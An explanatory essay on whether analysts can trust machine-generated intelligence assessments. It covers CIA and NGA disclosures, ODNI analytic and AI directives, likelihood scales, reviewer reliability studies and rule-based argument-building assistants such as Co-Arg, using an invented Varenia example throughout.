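# Can Analysts Trust Machine-Generated Intelligence Assessments? Review, Override and Learning from Feedback

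## What is a machine-generated intelligence assessment?

An intelligence assessment is a reasoned judgment on a question that the available facts do not settle, such as whether a government will test a missile or whether an armed group can attack an embassy. It contains a conclusion, the evidence, the assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion, and a statement of how likely the conclusion is. An assessment is machine-generated when software, called an analysis assistant, produces all or part of it, including the argument.

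Agencies write assessments because decision-makers cannot go and look for themselves. *AI and Expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers delegate both the sensing (recruiting sources, photographing missile sites, intercepting messages) and the sense-making, which includes writing assessments. When an analyst lets an AI assistant write part of an assessment, the analyst is delegating in turn to software, and the policymaker is one step further from the evidence.

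### Who writes an assessment, and what goes into it

In the United States, the people who write intelligence assessments are mostly all-source analysts, who combine reports from spies, intercepts, satellite images and public material. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* describes analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) as working from fragments of information and writing for policymakers. The National Intelligence Council, a group of analysts within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), writes assessments jointly with other agencies. ODNI also leads the President's Daily Brief. Joint authorship lets one agency's analysts test another's argument, but it has been less common lately. Officials quoted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, an extract from a Reuters report, said that the CIA stopped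 co-authoring with the council in 2025 and has since resumed on some assessments. A CIA spokesperson said that the agency "participates fully".

An assessment goes from its author to a reviewer, a person other than the author who must approve it or answer for it, and then to its readers. Those readers vary from one assessment to another. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), one of the few assessments that the public can read, is for policymakers, military personnel and domestic law enforcement. It deals mainly with threats over the following year and gives a cut-off date for its information, 14 March 2026, so readers can tell which events happened too late for it to consider.

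An invented example shows the parts of an assessment. An analyst must say whether Varenia will move its Second Armored Brigade to a disputed border by the end of June. The evidence is a satellite photograph of 3 June that shows forty empty rail flatcars beside the brigade's depot, and a report from a recruited source that the brigade's officers have had their leave cancelled from 10 June. The analyst assumes that the flatcars are for this brigade's tanks and that the cancelled leave is unrelated to the army's summer exercise. The analyst's judgment is that the brigade will move to the border by the end of June, with a likelihood of 70 percent.

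Any of these parts can be wrong even if the others are right. The source may be lying. If the summer exercise falls in June this year, the photograph and the source's report would still be accurate, but the judgment would lose most of its support. The 70 percent estimate is harder to prove wrong, because the brigade staying in its depot would not necessarily make the estimate wrong. Only a long run of such judgments would show whether the number was a good one.

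### Sorting, drafting and reporting

An intelligence agency's work is traditionally described as the intelligence cycle. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* lists the stages as collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination, and argues that agencies should rethink the cycle instead of using AI to run the same stages faster. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, makes a similar case and warns that US agencies risk becoming obsolete without change. The old stages still work well enough for the narrower purpose of describing what a machine did.

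Some tools only sort material for the analyst. In the Varenia case, such a tool would search thousands of photographs of rail yards and show the analyst the one with the flatcars. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and maps, has a system of this kind called NGA Maven. It locates objects in images and directs analysts to abnormal activity, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The CIA has used AI in a similar way for triage, translation and transcription, according to Ewbank's (2024) paper for the Aspen Institute. The analyst still draws every inference, but a sorting tool can skew the conclusion by leaving out a relevant photograph, and the analyst has no easy way to notice that it is missing.

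A drafting tool writes text that an analyst then accepts, changes or throws away. If asked about Varenia, it might propose the sentence about the brigade and a supporting paragraph. The CIA's Osiris falls somewhere between a sorting tool and a drafting tool. It writes annotated summaries of open sources, meaning public or commercially available data, and had thousands of users across the 18 US intelligence agencies, according to Fortune (2024). Summarizing newspaper reports is different from judging what will happen, though the choice of what to summarize can favor a particular judgment.

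A reporting system turns the material into a finished product for readers outside the team. It may produce the text before any analyst has formed a view of Varenia, so the reviewer, if there is one, may be the first person to think the question through.

Some machine work is much easier to check than other machine work, so the share of the text that a machine wrote is only part of what matters. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes AI-facilitated outputs from AI-generated ones. Facilitated outputs come from tasks that analysts could in principle do themselves, only more slowly. Generated outputs, in the preprint's narrower sense, rest on patterns that people would probably not have found on their own. An analyst can check a machine translation by having a linguist redo a page of it,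 but for a pattern drawn from millions of phone records there is often no human result to compare with. So a report that a machine wrote entirely from twenty translated articles may be easier to verify than a human-written report that relies on one such pattern.

The preprint adds a difficulty peculiar to intelligence. Many questions that agencies face concern events with no close precedent, so a system that learned from past cases has few relevant examples to draw on.

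### Two families of assistant

Assistants in the older family apply explicit rules. An analysis rule is a stored if-then pattern for breaking a hard question into easier ones. An analyst might teach the assistant to judge whether a unit will deploy by judging whether the unit is able to move, whether it is preparing to move, and whether its commanders have a reason to move it. Given the question about Varenia, the assistant applies the rule, looks for evidence on each smaller question, and combines the answers into a likelihood by a fixed method. A person can open any step and see which rule produced it. But somebody must first teach the assistant the rule, and a rule taken from one army's habits may be wrong about another's.

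The newer family runs on large language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Such an assistant can draft an assessment of the Varenian brigade although nobody taught it a rule about brigades, and that breadth explains most of its appeal. But its fluent text can be false, and it may "hallucinate", or produce statements with no basis in its sources. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, advised treating these models like a "crazy, drunk friend", as Fortune reported in 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the reasons in a draft are still generated text, like the conclusion, and may not match whatever produced it. Osiris belongs to this family. Ewbank described it as using a large language model with a chatbot on top. An agency can also combine the two families, using rules to structure the argument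 and a language model to read the documents.

### What agencies have disclosed

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes parts of the speech but only paraphrases the claim about the report.

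The accounts differ on how much people contributed. Semafor's headline was *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* uses the phrase "fully autonomous" and OODA Loop uses "autonomous", but both relied on the same Politico story, so they count as one source. SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls the report only "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*, which could mean that an analyst chose the question, picked the sources and rewrote half the draft. Without a transcript of the relevant sentence or a description of the procedure, the safest statement is that a machine generated a report and that the extent of human involvement is unknown.

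The report may not have been an assessment. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who attended the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. The directorate's reports typically pass on what a source said without judging what will happen next. If the blogger is right, the machine may have written up raw information, which is a far easier task than the Varenia question. No other account of the speech confirms this detail, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

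None of these accounts gives the report's subject, its length, the model used or the source material. They also omit who reviewed it, whether it reached a policymaker, and whether anyone later compared it with what happened. The announcement shows that the CIA was willing to produce such a report and say so publicly, but it provides no evidence about the report's quality.

The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. That total includes work such as data processing and translation, and does not show how many of the projects produce written text. Ellis was clearer about the agency's plans than about the news he announced. Within two years, according to Semafor, the agency wants "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms. Within a decade, it expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and to treat AI as an "autonomous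 mission partner".

Ellis also said that humans would go on making the important decisions, The Decoder reported. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), a variant of the Defense One story, adds that people would stay in the process. Ellis said the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards (the agencies' written rules for sound analysis). This is less reassuring than he presumably intended, because a key judgment is the conclusion of an assessment. An analyst who starts from a machine's version can still reject it, but has lost the chance to reach a view independently. The same assistant would also help check the draft it had helped write.

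Ellis also said that the CIA would spread its work over several vendors so that no single company could constrain it. This is sensible procurement, but it also means that the model behind an assistant may change, and a good record with one model does not automatically carry over to the next.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, returned to the subject on 30 June. In CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he spoke of widespread adoption of AI and of taking "smart risks", with corrections along the way. He said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment, and that the goal is now six months for most purchases. He was firm but general about human control, saying that "only people can decide which path to follow". He did not mention the machine-generated report or how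 anyone reviews one.

NGA had already gone further. In June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the agency was circulating products that no human had touched, each inside a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that the template includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, disseminated the product, or both. Software also fills in the matrix. Whitworth named military commanders, the secretary of defense and the president as people who need to know what they are looking at. He also said that for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a human may need to double-check the model.

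This weakens the claim that the CIA's report was the first without human involvement, unless the claim covers only written reports like the CIA's. NGA's products start from imagery, and Whitworth did not describe them as containing an argument with assumptions and a likelihood. In the Varenia case, the NGA product would be closer to "forty flatcars at the depot" than to "the brigade will move". The label is still useful because it records who did the work, though it doesn't show how often such products are correct. No comparable label has come to light for the CIA's report. NGA would not release the template or the full text of its disclosures.

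The public record is sparser elsewhere. The US Indo-Pacific Command deploys tools such as ChatDIA in as little as three months, according to SCSP. At the same summit, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued that analysts should experiment broadly but keep unrefined output away from policymakers. Semafor reported that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but did not say for what. Ukraine has used AI to process battlefield data, as Baxter describes in *Strengthening intelligence for the AI era*, but for targeting, which produces coordinates rather than a written judgment. The preprint on all-source analysts refers to open reporting on AI tools in agencies around the world. None of these sources describes an agency outside the United States issuing a machine-written assessment, though agencies could just as easily be keeping such assessments secret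 as choosing not to issue them.

### Trust, trustworthiness and persuasiveness

Everyday talk about "trusting AI" conflates three things that can vary independently. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is how much the system's conclusions and stated uncertainty deserve that reliance. Persuasiveness is an output's ability to get people to accept it, whether or not it is correct.

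Suppose an assistant has answered a hundred questions like the one about the Varenian brigade. It gave a likelihood of 70 percent each time, but the event happened in only 50 cases. Its engineers find and fix a fault that made it count a photograph twice whenever two agencies reported it. After that, events it rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. The drafts read the same as before and nobody tells the analysts about the fix, so the assistant has become more trustworthy without becoming more trusted or more persuasive.

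Now suppose the engineers leave the fault alone and improve the prose, so that the drafts are smoother and answer likely objections in advance. The drafts become more persuasive, and reviewers who do not know where a draft came from approve more of them, but the likelihoods are as poor as before. Trust does not rise either, because the analysts remember a bad miss from last winter and are as reluctant as ever to give the assistant a question. Trust alone rises if the software stays the same but the head of the office praises it at a staff meeting, and analysts then rely on it more and open fewer of the underlying sources.

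*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's own journal, argues that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Speakers at the SCSP summit worried about automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking), especially where an adversary has tampered with the data. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* points out that people also examine an output less carefully when it agrees with what they already believed. An analyst who has long expected Varenia to march would find the draft about the brigade persuasive even if it were badly written.

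If an agency measures only how many drafts its analysts accept, the better prose and the speech at the staff meeting will both look like progress, but the repair that made the likelihoods accurate will not show up.

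## What must an assessment show before a reviewer can defend it?

A reviewer who approves the draft on Varenia may later face a policymaker who asks where the 70 percent came from and why anyone should believe the source. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists what US agencies' drafts must contain to answer such questions. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst who wrote *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, traces the list to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. After that estimate, Congress ordered ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence.

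The directive has five broad standards. The first four, which are hard to judge from a text alone, require analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. The fifth consists of nine tradecraft standards, and a reviewer can look for most of these in the text. The directive never mentions AI, so reviewers have to work out how each standard applies to a machine-generated draft.

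### The nine tradecraft standards

**Sources.** An assessment must identify its sources and methods and describe whatever affects their quality, such as a source's access and motives, the age of the information, and the chance of deception. In the Varenia case, the reviewer would ask how the recruited source learned about the cancelled leave, and whether Varenia might have deliberately parked the flatcars where a satellite would see them. A language model can write "a reliable source with direct access" even if the original report contains no such information, and the reviewer can't tell from the phrase alone whether it does.

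**Uncertainty.** The author must state and explain both how likely the event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. If an assessment puts the likelihood at 70 percent, for example, the reviewer looks for the reasons behind that figure and for signs that would raise or lower it. The reviewer can retrace how a rule-based assistant reached its figure, but a language model may give a figure without calculating it.

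**Information, assumptions and judgments.** The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. A reader must be able to tell which is which, and the author must state any assumption the argument depends on and explain how the judgment would be affected if it were false. Smooth prose can easily obscure these distinctions. The phrase "the brigade's forty flatcars", for example, contains the assumption that the flatcars are for the brigade, although the photograph shows only that they stood beside its depot.

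**Alternatives.** The author must identify and assess other plausible hypotheses, especially where the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious effects. For Varenia, the obvious alternative is the summer exercise. A language model will supply alternatives whenever asked, so their presence proves little. The reviewer needs to know whether the model weighed the evidence for and against each one, or reached its conclusion first and then added weak alternatives.

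An assessment should state its implications for the people who will use it. A machine can produce a competent paragraph about regional stability without any information about the decision the policymaker faces, and a reviewer who also lacks that information will probably approve it.

An assessment's argument must put the main message first, draw its judgments from the evidence, and acknowledge significant contrary information. A reviewer can find a contradiction by reading the draft closely. Close reading will not reveal contrary information that the assistant never retrieved, because the draft will be consistent without it.

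**Change from earlier judgments.** If last month's assessment put the likelihood at 40 percent, this one must explain the rise, and the directive warns against using boilerplate to do so. A human author's figure normally changes because of new evidence or a change of mind. A machine's figure can also change because somebody reworded the question or the vendor replaced the model, and the draft may still attribute the change to the flatcars.

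**Accuracy.** Authors must make the most accurate judgments they can from the information available, and must not avoid hard ones for fear of being wrong. Most of this standard is about clarity. The author should state the likelihood, timing and nature of the event precisely enough for somebody to check the judgment later. A draft full of "could" and "may" fails because no event would contradict it.

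**Visual information.** Maps, tables and charts should clarify the message and also meet the other standards. A machine-drawn map with an arrow from the depot to the border would show a prediction in the same style as the depot's observed position.

A reviewer with only the finished text can therefore check some things well, such as whether assumptions are labeled. Other checks require the source documents, last month's assessment, or a record of what the assistant searched.

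### Likelihood and confidence

The directive defines seven levels of likelihood and provides two sets of terms for them. Analysts should use only one set. A product that mixes the sets must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
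| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The 70 percent estimate for Varenia corresponds to "likely" or "probable". Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence, the logic, and how well the analyst understands the topic. One analyst might reach 70 percent from a single photograph and a single source, and another from ten years of the brigade's movements and a dozen independent reports. The first should be much less confident and should expect the figure to shift with the next report.

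ODNI forbids stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. "We have high confidence that the brigade will probably move" breaks the rule. An acceptable version is "The brigade will probably move by the end of June. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on one photograph and one source." A machine can learn this pattern quickly, but the pattern doesn't help it determine whether "low" is the right word, which depends on the evidence.

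Britain has a similar scale with different boundaries. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a Cabinet Office body that sets standards for government analysts, publishes a Probability Yardstick that also has seven terms but leaves gaps between them. "Likely" covers roughly 55 to 75 percent and "highly likely" roughly 80 to 90, so an estimate of 78 percent is "likely" on the American scale but falls between two terms on the British one. The gaps discourage analysts from arguing about a percentage point at a boundary. The British scale also has a "realistic possibility", from about 40 to just under 50 percent, which has no exact American counterpart. Language models were presumably trained on both kinds of report, so a reviewer should check which country's vocabulary a draft uses.

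Human analysts do not always follow the scale. A practitioner who had written or edited thousands of assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and objected that nobody can forecast human behavior in steps of five percentage points. That objection is a little unfair, because the scale's boundaries are multiples of five but "likely" spans 25 points. Still, if most analysts write "likely" without thinking of the scale, a reader cannot assume that the word means 55 to 80 percent. A model that learned from their reports would pick up the same loose usage.

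### Sources a reader can find

The companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (number 206), applies to the types of product that each agency designates. It also predates the present generation of AI and does not mention it. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote must include an identifier that lets a reader find the document, and either the text or the note must describe the source's quality. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

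Two of its provisions matter more now than they did in 2015. Analysts should cite the most original source that gives the information in usable form. So if Osiris, the CIA's summarizing tool, condenses a Varenian newspaper article about army leave, the endnote should normally cite the article, and the analyst has to open it. Agencies must also keep, for at least a year, a record of sources that may change or disappear. ODNI gives a chat session transcript as an example of a source that an agency might not store systematically. In 2015 that presumably meant a chat between people, but read literally, the provision would also cover an analyst's session with a chatbot if the assessment cites it.

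ODNI has since filled part of the gap. In December 2024 it signed a supplementary standard, number 206-01, on citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it covers AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems. According to a summary by Pangea Research, the 2017 version had no rules on AI, and the new one requires enough detail about a tool for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. The summary likens a model's training data to a human source's access, and its accuracy rate to the source's reliability. The comparison is useful, but an agency can question a human source about a particular claim, whereas an overall accuracy rate is little help in judging whether the sentence on the flatcars is true. Checking whether a cited document supports the sentence that cites it is a separate task, covered in a later section.

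### The directive on AI

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, is the first of these directives to deal specifically with AI. ODNI signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and then amended it to reflect new executive orders. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so it covers rule-based assistants as well as language models.

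The central provision for a reviewer is that staff "shall remain responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions derived from AI. Staff must also be able to review and challenge AI recommendations, and to reject or replace them "when appropriate". Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark. They must keep inputs and outputs traceable as far as practicable and, where relevant, design AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. An assistant that cannot show an analyst which documents a paragraph is based on would be hard to reconcile with that last requirement.

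The exceptions are broad. An agency may omit the notice to recipients if it would interfere with operations, security or the protection of sources and methods, and those reasons could apply to much of what the CIA writes. Most of the directive also does not apply to free, publicly available AI that the agency has not modified and uses lawfully on the same terms as the public. An analyst who takes an idea about Varenia from a free public chatbot would still have to meet the ordinary analytic standards, but the duty to inform recipients would not apply.

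Directive 505 also addresses changes in AI performance, a problem that follows from the CIA's plan to use several vendors. Agencies must test their AI continuously or periodically for unexpected shifts in performance, and must give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously affect another agency's work. Each agency must also audit its AI and give users a way to report poor performance. The directive sets no minimum accuracy that an assistant must reach before an analyst may use it for an assessment.

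Directive 203 has changed little in the meantime. The current text replaced one from 2007. A technical amendment in December 2022 reorganized the office of the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicization, and another made training in the standards annual. ODNI's website gives June 2023 as the date of the latest approval, which probably refers to the training amendment. Neither amendment concerned AI. There is no known later revision, although ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list, describes the community's policies as under review for compliance with "Executive direction". Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was preparing a policy framework and standards for AI, mainly in connection with cybersecurity. The article does not mention the analytic standards.

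### Who owns the analysis?

Seven months before ODNI signed the AI directive, McMahon examined what a generative tool would need to meet two of the nine standards: separating information from assumptions and judgments, and analyzing alternatives. He chose them because they suit simple tests. He proposed an experiment but did not report one, so his paper gives requirements but no evidence on whether any tool meets them.

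McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team following a suspected spy. The team reports that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool that summarizes this as "the suspect drove evasively" has replaced three observations with an interpretation. McMahon would have the tool quote the observations first. It could then suggest that they may indicate counter-surveillance, and cite a document describing counter-surveillance so that the analyst can judge whether the description fits. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool must revise everything it built on the assumption that the driver was the suspect.

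The tool must offer a plausible alternative explanation, separate the facts from the assumptions supporting it, as it did for the first explanation, and show why it ranked the alternative second. In the surveillance case, the alternative might be a drunk driver, and the tool would have to cite the observation that makes a drunk driver less likely than a spy.

Most of this is sound, and an analyst can check some of it by opening the cited report. The requirement that a judgment "make sense", meaning that it is plausible and fits the evidence, is weaker, because reviewers most need to catch wrong answers that are plausible. McMahon also suggests a prompt telling the tool to separate information, assumptions and judgments. This would produce three labeled paragraphs, but the tool would be labeling its own text. If it mistook an assumption for a fact, the assumption would appear under "information",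 where a reviewer is least likely to question it.

McMahon argues that the human analyst must remain responsible for the assessment, and that Directive 203 should make this explicit. His draft addition to the directive's standard of objectivity would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He worries that the analyst's own view and the tool's suggestion become hard to tell apart. He cites studies of office workers in which some did better work with AI, while others relied on it too much and let it replace their own judgment.

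He also considered a simpler remedy, a note in each product on the role that AI played. The existing duty to describe "methodologies" could arguably require one already. But analysts may not know what role AI played. If a sorting tool chose which photographs reached an analyst's screen, the analyst could honestly write that no AI was involved.

The AI directive adopted the principle of human responsibility, but Directive 203 still lacks McMahon's wording. Under the AI directive, a named person answers for the Varenia assessment. McMahon's text would also require that person to have reached the judgment independently, which a reviewer would struggle to verify. An analyst who has read a good machine-written argument twice can explain it fluently and may sincerely believe he already held that view. The reviewer would learn more from a note of what the analyst thought before opening the draft.

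### Scoring a machine by the analysts' standards

The standards used to grade an analyst's report might also be used to grade the software. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) adapts a form that the Department of Homeland Security uses for human analysis. It rates a system on each of the nine standards from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent"). A 0 means the system gives no information that would help it meet the standard.

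They illustrate the ratings with a system that sorts reports into topics and summarizes them. The system gets a "good" for separating information from judgment if it shows how many reports a summary draws on, links to them, and comes with documents on its data, model and purpose. It rates poorly on presenting alternatives if it offers only one set of topics when the data are noisy enough to support several. The ratings also help developers see which stage of development needs work.

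The scorecard has the same limitation as the directive, most clearly in its rating for accuracy. Blasch and colleagues say that, to meet this standard, a system should state its judgments clearly and precisely and express absolute probabilities, such as "likely", rather than only relative ones, such as "more likely than before". A system could always do this and still be wrong about most of the events it calls likely. The paper's three worked cases are notional, so they do not show whether systems with high scores perform well.

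Salehi, Ba, Kim and colleagues tested the scorecard with 177 subject-matter experts in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023). They built two mock systems, one for checking identities at a security checkpoint and one for summarizing texts for an investigative report. Each had one version designed to score high on the scorecard and one designed to score low. After using the systems, the experts generally rated the high versions higher, and their ratings correlated strongly with how much they trusted the system. But the researchers cautioned that higher ratings may not mean the person and the machine perform better together.

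This is a good result for a developer who wants analysts to use a tool. A reviewer should be more cautious, because an agency that picked its assistant by scorecard could end up with the one its analysts like best.

### Do reviewers agree, and are good reports right?

ODNI applies the standards to human work, and says it evaluates hundreds of finished products from all the agencies and reports the results to Congress every year. Van Gelder (2019) examined the rating scale used for this and asked whether it is reliable, meaning that a report gets roughly the same score whoever rates it, and whether it is valid, meaning that it actually measures good analysis. He noted that the document describing the scale did not appear to be public.

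In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman, Kruger and colleagues tested how reliably people rate intelligence reports. Fifteen raters used a rubric based on Directive 203 to score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual raters' reliability was poor, despite training and practice in rating to a common level. Combining several raters' scores raised reliability to good or excellent, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report. They expected real problems to be harder than the hypothetical ones.

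Averaging scores from several raters makes them more reliable when the raters' individual quirks are independent. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 40 percent of the variation in one rater's scores reflects real differences between reports and the rest reflects that rater's quirks. The average of *k* raters' scores then has a reliability of 0.4*k* / (1 + 0.4(*k* − 1)), which is 0.67 for three raters and 0.87 for ten. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the raters share. If every reviewer gives extra credit for fluent prose, a panel of ten will agree closely and will overrate a language model's draft as much as one reviewer would.

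The result is a problem for the usual procedure, in which one reviewer approves a draft, because a different reviewer might have sent the same draft back. Machine drafts could make this worse because there would be more of them. An office that now has three people to read each assessment may not have enough staff for three to read each of fifty.

Researchers still largely don't know whether assessments that score well are more often correct. In *ODNI as an Analytic Ombudsman* (2019), Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identified three assumptions behind Directive 203: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Their two experiments found problems with applying the standards reliably. *Better Together* also left the link between the standards and accuracy to later research.

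It is reasonable to expect some link between meeting the standards and being right, because an author who has to write down the assumption about the summer exercise may go and look up its date. But the standards govern how an author presents and supports a judgment, and two authors can follow them and reach opposite conclusions. One might call the brigade's move likely and treat the exercise as the main alternative, while the other calls the move unlikely and treats the exercise as the main explanation. Both could describe the sources properly, flag the same assumption and use the right words for likelihood, and a reviewer could give both full marks. Only a long run of such judgments, compared with what actually happened, would show which author deserves more reliance.

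A human author usually meets the standards by doing the work they call for. Describing a source's access requires reading the source's file, and writing an honest paragraph on alternatives takes an afternoon of thinking about them. A well-made report by a person has therefore been at least some evidence that the analyst was careful. A language model can produce the same paragraphs in seconds whether or not that work was done, so a reviewer can no longer infer care from the finished text and has to check for it directly. For Varenia, that means opening the source's report and looking up the dates of the exercise.

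## How does an argument-building assistant show its reasoning?

A reviewer needs a record of the work behind a paragraph to know whether anyone did it. Some rule-based assistants record their work as an argument network, a diagram that links evidence to sub-hypotheses and sub-hypotheses to a conclusion, and shows the strength of each link. The Learning Agents Center at George Mason University in Virginia has built a series of these assistants for intelligence analysts, including TIACRITIS, Disciple-CD, Cogent and Co-Arg, which combines Cogent with a teamwork tool. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, funded Co-Arg through a $7.4 million contract, according to George Mason University.

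The American jurist John H. Wigmore introduced these diagrams in 1913 to show how evidence supports or refutes a claim in court. David Schum, a scholar of evidence who worked with the George Mason team, promoted their use in intelligence analysis. The assistants add a method for calculating how likely the conclusion is.

In Cogent and Co-Arg, the analyst proposes the possible answers and judges how credible and relevant each piece of evidence is. The software lays out the argument, combines the judgments and looks for gaps. A reviewer therefore has to check both the analyst's individual judgments and the rules that turn them into a conclusion.

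### From a question down to the evidence

*Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) trains new users with an example about an invented sect, Hakka, that may have chemical weapons. One way to show that Hakka has them is to show that it develops them, for which it would need expertise, production materials and funds. A source who has reported accurately in the past says that a member of Hakka has a bachelor's degree in chemistry, which is evidence for the sub-hypothesis about expertise. There is no evidence about funds, so the analyst enters an assumption that Hakka likely has them.

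A complete analysis has a separate network for each competing answer. Under each hypothesis, the arguments in its favor go on the left and those against it on the right. Each argument contains one or more simpler hypotheses, and the analyst keeps breaking these down until they can be judged from evidence. The conclusion is the answer with the highest probability. If no answer is more probable than the others, the analyst has to look for more evidence or think of new hypotheses.

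The network also helps the analyst decide what to look for. *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis*, by Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, uses the example of a canister of radioactive cesium missing from a company's warehouse. One hypothesis is that somebody stole it with a truck. If so, a truck must have entered the site, so the analyst checks the security guard's log and finds that a panel truck was there the day before the loss was discovered. A sub-hypothesis with nothing beneath it stays visible as a gap, whereas a written draft can leave the subject out.

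### Minimum and maximum

Each item of evidence needs two judgments. Its credibility is the probability that the evidence is true. Its relevance is the probability that the hypothesis is true if the evidence is true. The software then calculates the inferential force, which is the probability of the hypothesis given that item alone:

inferential force = minimum (credibility, relevance)

Evidence persuades only if it is both believable and relevant, so the weaker of the two limits how persuasive it is. Likewise, an argument whose sub-hypotheses must all be true takes the lowest of their probabilities. When any one of several arguments or items of evidence would be enough, the result is the highest of their values.

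Each judgment is a word or phrase that stands for a range of percentages. "Lacking support" covers everything up to 50 percent, and "barely likely" covers 50 to 55 percent. "Likely" starts at 55 percent, "more than likely" at 70, "very likely" at 80 and "almost certain" at 95, while "certain" means 100 percent.

Boicu and colleagues recommend moving from the evidence to the fact it reports, and only then to what the fact means. In the Hakka case, the source's credibility is "very likely", and a true report would make it "certain" that a member has a bachelor's degree in chemistry. The lower of these two ratings is "very likely", so that is the rating for the claim that a member has the degree. But the degree makes it only "likely" that Hakka has the expertise to develop chemical weapons, so that conclusion is rated "likely". A reviewer who disagrees can tell whether they dispute the source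 or what a chemistry graduate can do.

TIACRITIS originally let analysts combine sub-hypotheses by taking the minimum, the maximum, an average or a weighted sum. Two analysts who agreed on every piece of evidence could therefore have reached different conclusions by choosing different functions. The descriptions of Co-Arg and later systems mention only the minimum and maximum for this step.

### How far to believe a source

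An analyst can enter a source's credibility directly or let the assistant break it down. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2019) gives a pattern for assessing a person who reports something they observed directly. The person's credibility depends on their competence, veracity and accuracy, and veracity depends in turn on the truthfulness of the report and the trustworthiness of the person. To judge truthfulness, the analyst looks for other evidence that confirms or contradicts the report. To judge trustworthiness, the analyst considers the source's character, the record of their earlier reports, and whether this report serves any of their own goals.

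The earlier *Recognizing and Countering Biases in Intelligence Analysis with TIACRITIS* (Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, 2013) used a slightly different breakdown. Competence covered whether the source could have seen what he reported and would have understood it. The other attributes were veracity, objectivity and the quality of the source's senses under the conditions of observation. These distinctions matter because honest people can be wrong. A truthful officer may believe that a war is coming because he wants one, or may have seen the tanks at night from two kilometers away.

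Analysts often have no information on one of these qualities, so the 2019 pattern limits how credible the remaining ones can make a source. Competence, veracity and accuracy together can make a source's credibility "certain". Competence and veracity without accuracy can make it at most "likely", and veracity alone at most "barely likely".

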